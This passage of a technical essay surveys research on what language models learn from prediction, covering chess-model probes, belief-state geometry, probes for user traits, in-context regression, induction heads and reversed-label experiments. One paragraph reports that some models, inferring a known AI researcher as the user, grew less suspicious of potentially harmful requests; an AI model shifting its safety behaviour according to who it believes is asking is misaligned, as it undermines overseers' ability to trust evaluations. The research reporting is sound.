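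They do disagree about how far a system trained on text can get. Bender and Koller expect the octopus's messages to diverge eventually from those of a speaker who knows the world, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. It would need to do so only if it stores whole replies. If it has learned how descriptions of ropes, levers and coconuts combine, it may say something useful about a catapult that nobody has described before. Bender and Koller assume that training on text does not teach a system to combine descriptions in this way, which is an empirical question. The example of the photographs is stronger, because nothing in the training data could link the word "dog" to a region of a picture.

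The bear example is a poor test of the dispute today. In 2019, GPT-2 answered A's plea with "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants do far better, but Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover systems whose training data mark semantic relations or otherwise go beyond form, and post-training arguably supplies such data. Learning a new word from a prompt doesn't settle the dispute either, because both views of meaning allow it. The definition of "drosk" relates it to familiar words, so a model could answer correctly about Carla's spoon even if it had never connected the word "spoon" with actual spoons.

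### Player skill in chess transcripts

Chess provides a cleaner test, because researchers can check the facts about both the game and its players. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 25 and 50 million weights, on the transcripts of 16 million online games. The models were given only strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with no rules or ratings, and learned to predict the next character. The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a game in the training data beyond the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying stored games.

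A linear probe on the larger model's activations identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a probe on a network with random weights. Karvonen then tested whether the model used this information. He chose a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the transcript unchanged. If the model now treated the piece as gone, its next moves should be legal on a board without it. They were legal on that board 92% of the time, compared with about 41% without the intervention.

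Inferring the players' skill is closer to inferring who is writing. Lichess, the site the games came from, gives every player an Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. A probe trained to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050 was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model and 69.3% for a network with random weights. Training therefore made skill easier to read from the activations. But the comparison doesn't show how well a classifier could have predicted skill directly from the moves, for example from the choice of opening.

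For the intervention, Karvonen averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a "skill vector". He added or subtracted this vector from the models' activations while they played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. Some games began with 20 random moves.

| Model and starting position | Win rate, unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
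|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, standard board | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The losses alone would prove little, since almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, although Karvonen found that more than 98% of its moves stayed legal. Damage is a much less likely explanation for the win rate rising from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that 20 random moves look like weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves, and adding the vector partly reverses this. The probe supports his explanation, as it classified 99.4% of such games as low in skill. The vector might also carry other differences between strong and weak games, such as the positions they reach. But the result fits the theory well, because training a model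 to predict moves doesn't reward it for playing better than the people whose game it seems to be continuing.

### The geometry of an ideal observer's beliefs

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with only a few hidden states. Researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal reader should believe about such a process, which they cannot do for a chess player. The reader knows the process but has to infer its current state from the tokens, so the reader's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state, that changes with every token.

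One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who arrives in the middle and sees "0, 1" knows that the random digit comes next, followed by a 0. After "1, 0", the observer cannot tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the fixed one, so the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The next-token probabilities are the same in both cases, but the predictions for later tokens differ. A model that kept only those probabilities would lose information it needs one step later.

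For a process with three hidden states, one can plot every belief as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. In the main experiment, the beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the probabilities of the three states, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal.

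Regression can find a pattern that is not there, so the experiment included several checks. The structure emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the remaining 80%. Shuffling which belief belonged to which input made the points collapse to the centre of the triangle.

In another process, many beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² (the share of the variation that a fit explains) of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer had evidently kept information that matters only for later tokens, although the researchers had to combine activations from all layers to find it.

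This is strong evidence that training on prediction can produce something like an ideal observer's beliefs, at least for processes with three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the transformer uses these representations to update its beliefs. They also cite a transformer with weights set by hand that predicts one of the processes perfectly without representing beliefs in this linear form, so good prediction does not require that form, even though gradient descent produced it. They suggest, but did not test, that the theory extends to people, with each user as a component that the model must identify from context.

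### Traits of users and the words that reveal them

The same method becomes harder to interpret when the hidden fact is a person's age or education. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares published probes with a "floor", the score that a simple classifier can reach from the input alone. One set of probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, a post-trained model, with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg's classifier used only short sequences of text from the conversations and reached 92% to 98%. The users in these conversations were role-played to reveal the attribute, so the probes may have detected only what the words revealed. Garg says the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out an internal representation of the user.

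Probes can score well above the floor set by simpler classifiers. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear probe labelled each square as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" with 99% accuracy, compared with 81% for a classifier that knew who had placed each disc but did not simulate the captures that flip discs over. Changing the wording between training and testing also helps distinguish probes from text classifiers. Probes for truth, trained on statements comparing numbers, reached 97% accuracy on statements about Spanish translations, while a text classifier trained the same way scored 49%, about chance.

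This kind of test gives a weaker result when applied to users. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used linear probes to study how models infer demographic traits from stereotyped cues over a dialogue. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on requests that began with an explicit cue about the user, then tested them on real conversations. The probes' F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.98 or more to between 0.39 and 0.43. The probes had apparently learned to recognise the cues rather than a general representation of the user. But the comparison may exaggerate the failure, because the labels for the cued requests came from the cues, while those for the real conversations came from the model's own answers about the user.

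Holmov and colleagues studied what a model infers about a user, whether or not the inference is true. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user. They then compressed its activations into 128 numbers and wrote these into a copy of the model, training the compression so that the copy gave the same answers. The copy was given only the question, not the conversation, so it could not read the answers from the user's words.

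Next, they edited the 128 numbers, for example from the average for users the model took to be men towards the average for women. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the answers, while a random vector of the same size changed 13%. In Qwen3-8B, a random vector changed 27%, and the edit about twice as many. The edits were not very selective, since in Llama they also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. The test questions were of the same kind as those used in training, but the edits also had effects elsewhere, including on a story's protagonist and on how often the model refused requests.

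Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, matched each conversation that contained a demographic cue with a neutral version to control for other differences. In five models, an internal signal correlated with the resulting changes in recommendations, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. Removing a signal gives better evidence that a model ordinarily uses it than adding a vector does, because adding one may push the model into a state it would never reach by itself. The signal may still represent the cue's associations, such as products that often appear near certain words, rather than a person who has the trait.

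Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *User awareness in frontier models* that models can recognise some authors from writing style alone. When the inferred user was a known AI researcher, models including Claude Sonnet 5 could report less confidence about their own behaviour and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, though the effects varied between models and individuals. Style is a surface cue, but identifying an author from it is still an inference about the source. Controls for surface cues can therefore show whether a model combines the evidence in a text into an inference that transfers to new wording and affects what it writes. They should not be expected to show that the model goes beyond the text, because the text is all the evidence it has.

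These experiments on users mostly concern post-trained models, so they provide little evidence about next-token prediction. *Represented but misread* (2026) is more suitable because it uses probes for authorship on both the base and final versions of six model families. It compares these probes with classifiers based on character sequences, word sequences and 14 statistics such as sentence length, and with a probe on the word representations before the network processes them. Its thesis is that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. If so, a new behaviour after post-training may depend on information that the base model already had.

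### The author and the person prompting

A base model treats a prompt as the beginning of a document, and the person who typed it may not be part of that document. If the prompt is "Name three causes of the First World War," the next line is probably another question if the document is an exam paper, or an answer if it is a student's notes. A base model that writes a second exam question may have inferred the kind of document correctly, even though it has not done what the person wanted.

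The author that a model infers can also be fictional. Andreas describes an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans on questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. The experimenters were measuring truthfulness each time, so the difference came from the author that the prompt implied, although some of the improvement with the professor may have come from the prompt's explicit request for truth.

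Models learn to treat the prompt as a request to fulfil mostly during post-training. A base model can already continue a text in which one person asks and another answers, because the web contains many such pages. But post-training makes the helpful reply the default, even when the prompt would more naturally continue in some other way. Andreas's opening examples, in which a physicist and a novice predict different results for the same experiment, came from a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so they cannot show what prediction alone would have produced.

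Ordinary benchmarks score only the assistant's reply, so they give little evidence of whether the model can also predict the user. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) propose testing this by having the model write the user's next message.

Because of the difference between author and prompter, a base model could answer a question about a new definition wrongly even if it could have applied the definition. If a prompt defines "drosk" and then asks about Carla's spoon, the model has to infer that whoever writes the answers will follow the definition. It might answer wrongly because it mistakes the text for a quiz with careless contestants or a comic story.

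## Small models trained on data the experimenter controls

Nobody can list everything in the training text of a large language model, so it is hard to show that a task in a prompt is new to the model. Some experimenters avoid this problem by training small models on data they generate themselves. They know every task in the training data and how often it occurred, and sometimes they can calculate what a perfect predictor would predict. But the data look little like English.

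### Learning a linear function from examples

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer on lists of numbers instead of words. Each list came from one linear function, which multiplies the 20 numbers in an input x by 20 coefficients w and adds the results to give the output y = w·x. The model received x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and had to predict each output from its input and the pairs before it. Each list had new random coefficients, so learning the coefficients for one list did not help the model predict the outputs in another.

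Twenty examples determine 20 coefficients exactly, so least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, makes no error with 20 or more. The transformer's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1.

The transformer's accuracy is hard to explain as retrieval of a similar function from training. It was trained on 32 million functions, and even the closest match among them would leave an average error of about 0.2. When the experimenters trained on only 10,000 functions, the closest match would have left an error of about 0.5, yet the model did about as well as before. It also stayed fairly accurate when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance when the outputs contained noise that was absent in training.

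These results rule out retrieval of a single stored function, but not a blend of several. Any set of 20 coefficients is a weighted sum of 20 linearly independent sets, so a model that had stored 10,000 functions could in principle reproduce a new one by mixing them in the right proportions. Testing this version of the interpolation account requires specifying how the proportions would depend on the prompt.

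### Blending stored tasks or solving new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this for linear functions with eight coefficients. They drew M functions at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and trained models only on those. Each training sequence contained up to 16 examples of one function, with noise added to the outputs. They varied M up to about a million, and tested each model on its training functions and on new ones from the same distribution.

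They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors, each of which estimates the coefficients from the examples in the prompt. One predictor blends the stored functions:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Eₗ / 2σ²)

Here wᵢ is the i-th stored function, Eᵢ is its total squared error on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Functions that fit the examples better get more weight. The formula is the weighted average from the mathematical argument, with M equally common sources, and an exact version of interpolation between stored tasks. No predictor can have a lower expected loss on the training functions.

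The other predictor is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs in the prompt, y is the list of their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Without the term σ²I, the formula would be least squares. That term pulls the estimate towards zero, which prevents a few noisy examples from having too much influence. The formula contains no stored function. Ridge regression is the best predictor when the function may be any draw from the Gaussian distribution.

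A case with one coefficient shows how much the two predictors can differ. Suppose the stored slopes are 1 and 3, the true slope is 2.4, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment. Every example has x = 1 and happens to give y = 2.4.

| Examples in the prompt | Estimate from blending slopes 1 and 3 | Estimate from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.26 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.36 |

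If the true slope is 2.4, a mixture of 30% of slope 1 and 70% of slope 3 would be exactly right. But each weight is the probability of that stored slope, and with more evidence the probability of slope 3, the closer one, approaches 100%. The blend therefore settles on 3, while ridge regression approaches 2.4.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the blend. It did very well on the functions it had trained on and poorly on new ones. With more functions, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) functions, training longer on the same set brought the model closer to the blend, as one would expect if it was learning its stored functions more thoroughly. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) functions, longer training brought it closer to ridge regression instead. In a smaller transformer, this change came between 2¹¹ and 2¹² functions.

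When trained on 32,768 functions, the model saw nearly 4,000 sequences from each one, yet it solved new functions about as well as ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues calculated the predictions that blending the stored functions would give and found them much worse than ridge regression on new functions, so blending even this many functions doesn't explain the result. They also tested whether the model might have stored the functions imprecisely, by replacing each stored function with a small cloud of similar functions and choosing the cloud size that worked best on new ones. The transformer still outperformed this smoothed blend.

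They also tested functions partway between two stored ones, where interpolation should work best. With 32 training functions, the transformer matched the blend all the way from one stored function to the other and did poorly in the middle. With 32,768, it matched ridge regression even at the midpoint. When they increased the number of coefficients from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only roughly doubled each time. The number of stored functions needed to cover the space of possible functions grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so coverage can't explain the success.

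This is strong evidence that these models, at least, do not interpolate between stored tasks above the threshold, and good evidence that they do below it. But as with the coins of unknown bias, the weights already held the method and the prompt supplied only numbers, eight of them here.

The result also supports the mathematical argument's premise that training finds solutions which generalise beyond its sample, at least when the sample is varied enough. Above the threshold, the transformer had a higher loss on its training functions than the blend would have had, so the loss alone cannot explain why it solved new ones. Raventós and colleagues suggest that some form of implicit regularisation explains it. Adding a penalty on large weights, which is a form of explicit regularisation, lowered the threshold but also made the models less accurate.

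### Whether the general method lasts

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation of why training would favour a general solution with a higher loss. They treat the transformer's output as a mixture of a memorising predictor, such as the blend above, and a generalising one, such as ridge regression. The log odds in favour of memorising are

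η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and ΔC is how much more complex it is. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence accumulates in training. The memorising predictor's share of the mixture is 1 / (1 + e^(−η)).

A program that memorises has to list every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, while a general method stays the same length. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the general method scores better. As N grows, the memorising program's lower loss counts for more, and that program can eventually score better instead. This switch takes longer when there are more tasks.

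Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor, and fitted only three parameters in each setting. For linear regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions. This figure covers only sequences from the training tasks, and the researchers chose the two predictors because they already described the models well.

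The two groups disagree about what happens with many tasks. Raventós and colleagues extended the training of their smaller model to two million steps, and above the threshold the model kept approaching ridge regression. In a different task, predicting the next ball drawn from an urn, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many urns. A finite experiment cannot distinguish a very slow drift from none. Under the formula, the reversal could also take practically forever if the two predictors give nearly the same answers, so the disagreement may matter little for a model's behaviour in practice.

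### Bursts and rare items

In the regression experiments, every training sequence was a series of examples from one task. Ordinary text is not arranged like this. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked which features of ordinary data lead to in-context learning when a model could also succeed by memorising.

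The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence showed eight labelled drawings and then a ninth, whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could store the label in its weights. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth drawing's character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy the label from there.

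To measure in-context learning, the experimenters took two characters that had never appeared in training, assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random, and showed the model four drawings of each before the question. To measure in-weight learning, they asked about characters from training and showed no drawings of the tested character before the question.

In-context learning became stronger with more bursty sequences and with more characters. It also became stronger when a character could have several labels, as long as the label stayed the same within a sequence. Words have similar properties. A rare name that appears once on a page is likely to appear there again, and many words change sense from one document to another.

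Most of these changes weakened in-weight learning. The model could do both in-weight and in-context learning when some characters were very common and most were rare, with a character's frequency inversely proportional to its rank. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. The model stored the labels of the ten most common characters in its weights and used the context for new ones.

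Recurrent networks with the same number of weights never did better than chance on the in-context test, so suitable data are not enough for every architecture. This result may not hold for other tasks, since Xie and colleagues' recurrent network outperformed their transformers on prompts built from the concepts in its training data.

### How an induction head works

Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, are one way for a transformer to use new items in its prompt. A transformer processes text in layers, and its attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Suppose that the text is "Mr. Zorbel sat down. Then Mr." Two heads in different layers can predict the name as follows:

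1. In an earlier layer, a head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Zorbel" now contains the information that "Mr." came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mr." searches the earlier positions for one with a record of "Mr." and finds "Zorbel".
3. The induction head copies the token from that position, which raises the probability that "Zorbel" comes next.

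The procedure works for a name that never appeared in training, because it depends only on where the tokens are. With Omniglot characters, the head has to find a similar drawing instead of an identical token, and then copies the label that followed it.

Copying alone would not let a model answer the question about Carla's spoon, which uses the invented word "drosk". The definition follows an earlier "drosk" in the prompt, but the question needs a yes or a no. An induction head could help the model find the definition, but some other computation would have to apply it.

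### When memory displaces context

An induction head always gives some attention to positions that don't match. Each earlier position gets a score for how well it matches, and its share of the attention is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all positions. If one of eight examples matches and scores five points higher than each of the others, it gets about 95.5% of the attention, and the rest goes to the other seven, whose labels may be wrong.

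Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, built a theory on this limitation. (The lead author is not the Chan of the Omniglot experiments.) Their simplified model combines two predictors:

f = α g + (1 − α) h

The in-weight predictor g stores a separate answer for each item, while the in-context predictor h copies labels from similar items in the prompt. The weight α can differ from prompt to prompt, and training moves it towards whichever predictor has the lower loss.

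The in-weight predictor improves each time an item recurs. With ten possible labels, a standard estimator that has seen an item N times, always with the same label, gives that label a probability of (N + 0.5) / (N + 5), which is 25% after one occurrence, 70% after ten and 95.7% after a hundred. If copying from context gives the right label a probability of 95.5%, the in-weight predictor becomes better after about 95 occurrences. The model therefore stores the labels of frequent items in its weights and continues to use the context for rare ones. As training goes on, rare items also accumulate occurrences, so in-context learning can fade.

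Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already reported this fading in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They repeated the Omniglot experiment with only bursty sequences, so that copying from the context would always give the right answer, and trained for up to 100 times as many steps. Accuracy on the in-context test peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. A model can therefore reach a lower loss without relying more on its context.

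Deeper networks did not prevent the decline, but wider networks slowed it. The wider networks were better at memorising, but not consistently better at in-context learning when the data allowed only in-context learning. Singh and colleagues conclude that width probably helps by reducing competition for space inside the network. Training on more characters also slowed the decline, as did a moderately uneven distribution of frequencies. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline, at least for as long as the training ran, but left the model with little in-weight learning.

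Imperfect attention may explain the fading here too, since paying even a little attention to wrong labels eventually favours memory. Chan, Chen and colleagues do not settle this case. They found examples in which in-context learning persisted even though memory could also have solved the task, so fading is not inevitable. They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google, to memorise certain data, and found that this could reduce its in-context learning.

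### Symbols with a new meaning in every sequence

An experimenter can also make memorising the meanings of symbols useless by changing them in every sequence. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) did this with finite groups in *In-Context Algebra*. A group is a set of elements with a rule that combines any two of them into a third and satisfies certain laws, such as the hours on a clock under addition. One element, the identity, leaves any element it is combined with unchanged. Combining a fixed element with each element in turn gives every element of the group exactly once.

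Each training sequence contained 200 facts such as "ab = c", written with 16 symbols. The experimenters assigned the symbols to group elements at random for every sequence, so "a" might be the identity in one sequence and another element in the next. There are about 29 billion ways to assign the elements of a ten-element group to 16 symbols. The model was a four-layer transformer trained only on next-token prediction.

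In a long sequence, about 90% of the answers appear earlier, so a high score could come from copying. Todd and colleagues therefore tested combinations for which neither "xy" nor "yx" had appeared in the sequence. Accuracy on these was low early in training, then rose abruptly and ended near 100%. It was also near 100% for eight-element groups that they had left out of the training data.

A model can work out a missing answer by elimination. Suppose a group consists of q, r and s, and the sequence contains "rq = r" and "rr = s". Combining r with each element must give every element once, and only q is left, so rs = q.

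Todd and colleagues found evidence of this method inside the transformer. One part of the activations represented which symbols belonged to the same group, and another represented which answers the earlier facts had ruled out. They transferred one of these parts from one sequence to another and checked whether the answer changed as it should if the transformer used this method. When they transferred the part that represented group membership, the answer changed this way 99.8% of the time.

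The transformer also used the identity. One attention head raised the probability of both symbols in the question, and another lowered the probability of the identity, leaving the correct answer. The second head also did most of the copying. When the experimenters inserted a false fact alongside the true one, this head raised the probability of both answers, as expected if it relies on the prompt rather than a stored table.

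The model was much weaker at chaining facts. Groups obey the associative law, (xy)z = x(yz), which sometimes lets one derive an answer from three other facts. On problems designed to test this, accuracy was only about 60%, and it was the last to improve during training. Solving new groups therefore did not require every kind of inference that the laws allow.

Accuracy collapsed on magmas, in which the rule for combining elements need not obey any law. This is weak evidence of a failure to learn, because no one can work out a missing entry in a randomly filled table from the other entries. On groups, the model's success was task learning, since no stored meaning of "a" could have given the answer, but the model relied on laws it had learned in training.

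### Patterns missing from the training data

Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, studied training data made of sentences instead of solved examples. They began with analogies, such as a list of countries and their capitals that ends with a country. They proved that a model can complete such a list just by learning which words tend to occur together, without information about word order. The last country often appeared near its capital in the training data, so the model predicts that capital.

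Such success need not involve learning from the examples. On one artificial corpus, a model that ignored word order named the right capital 81% of the time after one example but only 65% after five. Examples did raise its accuracy at predicting each country's three-letter Olympic code, from 15% to 79%. The corpus paired countries with both capitals and codes, so the examples showed which of the two to give, and the model could recognise the task without attention.

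Co-occurrence may also matter in real language models. Meta's LLaMA 2 completed lists of countries and capitals correctly 96% of the time when the last country's capital was its largest city, and 58% of the time when it was not. Larger cities are mentioned more often, so co-occurrence could explain the gap, but the model may simply have learned those capitals better.

Word order matters for abstract patterns. Wibisono and Wang trained transformers on sequences such as "aba cdc efe", in which the third letter of each block repeats the first. They then gave the models "abb cdd ef", where the examples suggest that the next letter is f. Models with one layer and models with five almost always failed, and a proof shows that even a model with the lowest possible loss would predict e.

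Analogies failed in a similar way when the two words of a pair were always the first and last words of a six-word training sentence. Given "country, capital, country, capital, country", a perfect predictor treats the prompt as the first five words of such a sentence and completes it with the capital of the first country rather than the third.

These failures are weak evidence about whether prediction can teach a model to learn from context, because the training data contained only one pattern, and a model could predict it perfectly without considering any other. Wibisono and Wang also trained on two patterns, one repeating the first letter of a block and the other repeating the second. A five-layer transformer could then use one block to complete the next correctly 97% to 98% of the time, while a one-layer transformer was right only about half the time. They did not test whether training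 on hundreds of patterns would enable a model to learn a new one from context, as training on many functions did in the regression experiments.

Small irregularities in the training data can also affect scores. In another experiment, every training sequence contained one irrelevant token, inserted anywhere except at the end, while the test prompts had none. The models scored between 0% and 10%. At the final blank of a test prompt, a perfect model of the training data would predict the irrelevant token, because it had not yet appeared. When the irrelevant tokens came in groups of three that never interrupted a pattern, the best models scored close to 100%.

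### What carries over to human text

The algebra experiment shows that next-token prediction can produce learning from the prompt without any post-training. The other experiments used related objectives. The regression models minimised squared error, and the Omniglot models predicted only the final label. What each model learned depended on its training data, so the results do not show that training on prediction always teaches a model to learn from the prompt.

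Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks, or how to measure the diversity of those tasks. Translation from French, for example, could count as one task or as thousands, one for each kind of sentence. Without a way to count tasks, nobody can say whether human text lies above the threshold, although its variety makes that plausible.

The competition between memory and context probably carries over to large language models, at least in outline. A common word such as "spoon" occurs so often that the weights will store its usual meaning, while an invented word has no stored meaning to compete with its definition. The theory therefore suggests that a model should learn an invented word from a prompt more easily than a new meaning for a familiar one. Text also has the features that slowed the fading of in-context learning in small models, and Singh and colleagues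 suggest that this may be why nobody had documented such fading in large language models by 2023.

The small models in these experiments inferred a function, a label or the role of a symbol from examples, not from a definition in words. The definition of "drosk" gives no examples and relies on familiar words, so using it requires in-weight learning, which competed with in-context learning in the Omniglot experiments.

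## Altering the examples given to a trained model

An experimenter can still control the examples in the prompt after a large language model has been trained. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". The experimenter keeps the reviews, changes the labels, and checks whether the model's answers change too. If they don't, the model was probably using the examples only to recognise the task. If the answers follow the new labels, the model has used the pairing of reviews with labels, which Pan and colleagues treat as the sign of task learning.

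### A prompt with reversed labels

| Review | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a superb cast. | negative |
| I walked out after half an hour. | positive |
| The best thriller in years. | negative |
| Clumsy, loud and far too long. | positive |
| A dull script and wooden acting. | ? |

If the model only recognises the task, it will answer "negative", because the reviews and labels suggest sentiment classification and its weights supply the usual answer. It will give the same answer if it blends stored passages, since complaints about acting seldom appear next to the word "positive". If it learns from how the examples pair reviews with labels, it will answer "positive". Interpolation between stored tasks could lead to either answer, because the model might have stored a task such as "give the opposite" and mix it with sentiment classification.

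Arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for bad reviews and "bar" for good ones, remove the conflict with the usual meanings. A model that only recognised the task would have to guess, while one that learned the pairing would answer "foo" for a bad review.

How readily a learner follows reversed labels also depends on how strongly it expected the usual ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) treats changed labels as evidence that updates a prior, which for two labels amounts to a count of imaginary past observations. Suppose the prior is worth 20 observations, 18 of them with the usual label. After n reversed examples, the probability of the reversed label is

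(2 + n) / (20 + n)

If a learner's prior is worth 20 observations, 2 of them with the reversed label, it gives that label a probability of 10% with no examples, 50% after 16 reversed examples and 65% after 32. If the prior is worth 200 observations in the same proportions, the probability is only 22% after 32 examples and reaches 50% after 160. Both learners update by the same rule, but the second would seem to have learned nothing in a test with 32 examples. Failure to follow reversed labels is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot learn.

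Random labels are an even less decisive test. On average, half of them match the usual labels, so the evidence cancels out. After 32 random labels, the first learner would still give the usual label a probability of about 65%, and its answers would look like pure task recognition.

### Random, reversed and arbitrary labels

An experiment with random labels shaped the debate. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes had larger effects. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points for most of the models tested, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce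 the label itself.

Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model what kind of text and labels to expect, while the link between text and labels comes from training. They wrote that, on a strict definition of learning, their findings suggest that models "do not learn new tasks at test time". There were exceptions to the average results, though. On a set of financial news sentences, the model GPT-J scored nearly 14 points lower with random labels. When every label was wrong, its classification score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no examples.

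In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each class and reversed some or all of the labels. They scored the answers against the usual labels, so a model that followed the reversed ones would score below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers as more labels were reversed. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a post-trained OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label reversed, so it followed the prompt more than three times in four. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion weights, fell to as low as 31%. PaLM had no post-training, so next-token prediction was enough to produce the ability to follow reversed labels.

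The original GPT-3 fell only to about 50%. This drop doesn't fit pure task recognition, because the labels should then have made no difference, but GPT-3 did not follow the new mapping either. The examples may have offset GPT-3's prior without outweighing it, as in the calculation above when the evidence and the prior are about equally strong.

Arbitrary labels gave a clearer result. Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and arbitrary labels on 16 classification datasets. Their arbitrary labels were numbers, which they reassigned for every prompt because they found that even "0" has a negative association. With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for models with 350 million weights. It stayed roughly the same with larger models or more examples, whereas accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and Meta's OPT-66B did about as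 well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones.

GPT-3 could therefore learn new labels for two classes, though it could not fully swap the familiar ones. The theory of competition between memory and context predicts this difference, since a number has little stored meaning to compete with the prompt. Post-training can widen the difference. Wei and colleagues found that the smallest version of Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM after instruction tuning, beat its base model by 9.6 points on arbitrary labels, but no version of Flan-PaLM got below chance on reversed ones. Instruction tuning rewards conventionally correct answers, so a tuned model may ignore reversed labels as mistakes.

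Longer prompts don't seem to remove the preference for familiar labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared usual and reversed labels using as many examples as the experimenters could give each model on each task. Models usually still did significantly worse with reversed labels.

Following arbitrary labels is task learning, but it requires the model to learn very little from the prompt. There are only two ways to match two labels with good and bad reviews, so once a model has recognised that the examples concern sentiment, it needs just one more bit of information from them. It already learned to distinguish praise from complaint in training. A model could pass every test of this kind by attaching new names to old categories. That would not help it with Carla's spoon, where the nearest familiar category gives the wrong answer.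 Pan and colleagues also found that accuracy with arbitrary labels improved less with model size and the number of examples when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is a harder distinction than sentiment.

Wei and colleagues' largest models could also do linear classification with arbitrary labels. The boundary between the classes is a threshold on a weighted sum of numbers, and the model has to infer it from the examples. This task is closer to the regression experiments with small transformers, and the prompt has to supply much more than a name.

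### Rules over artificial symbols

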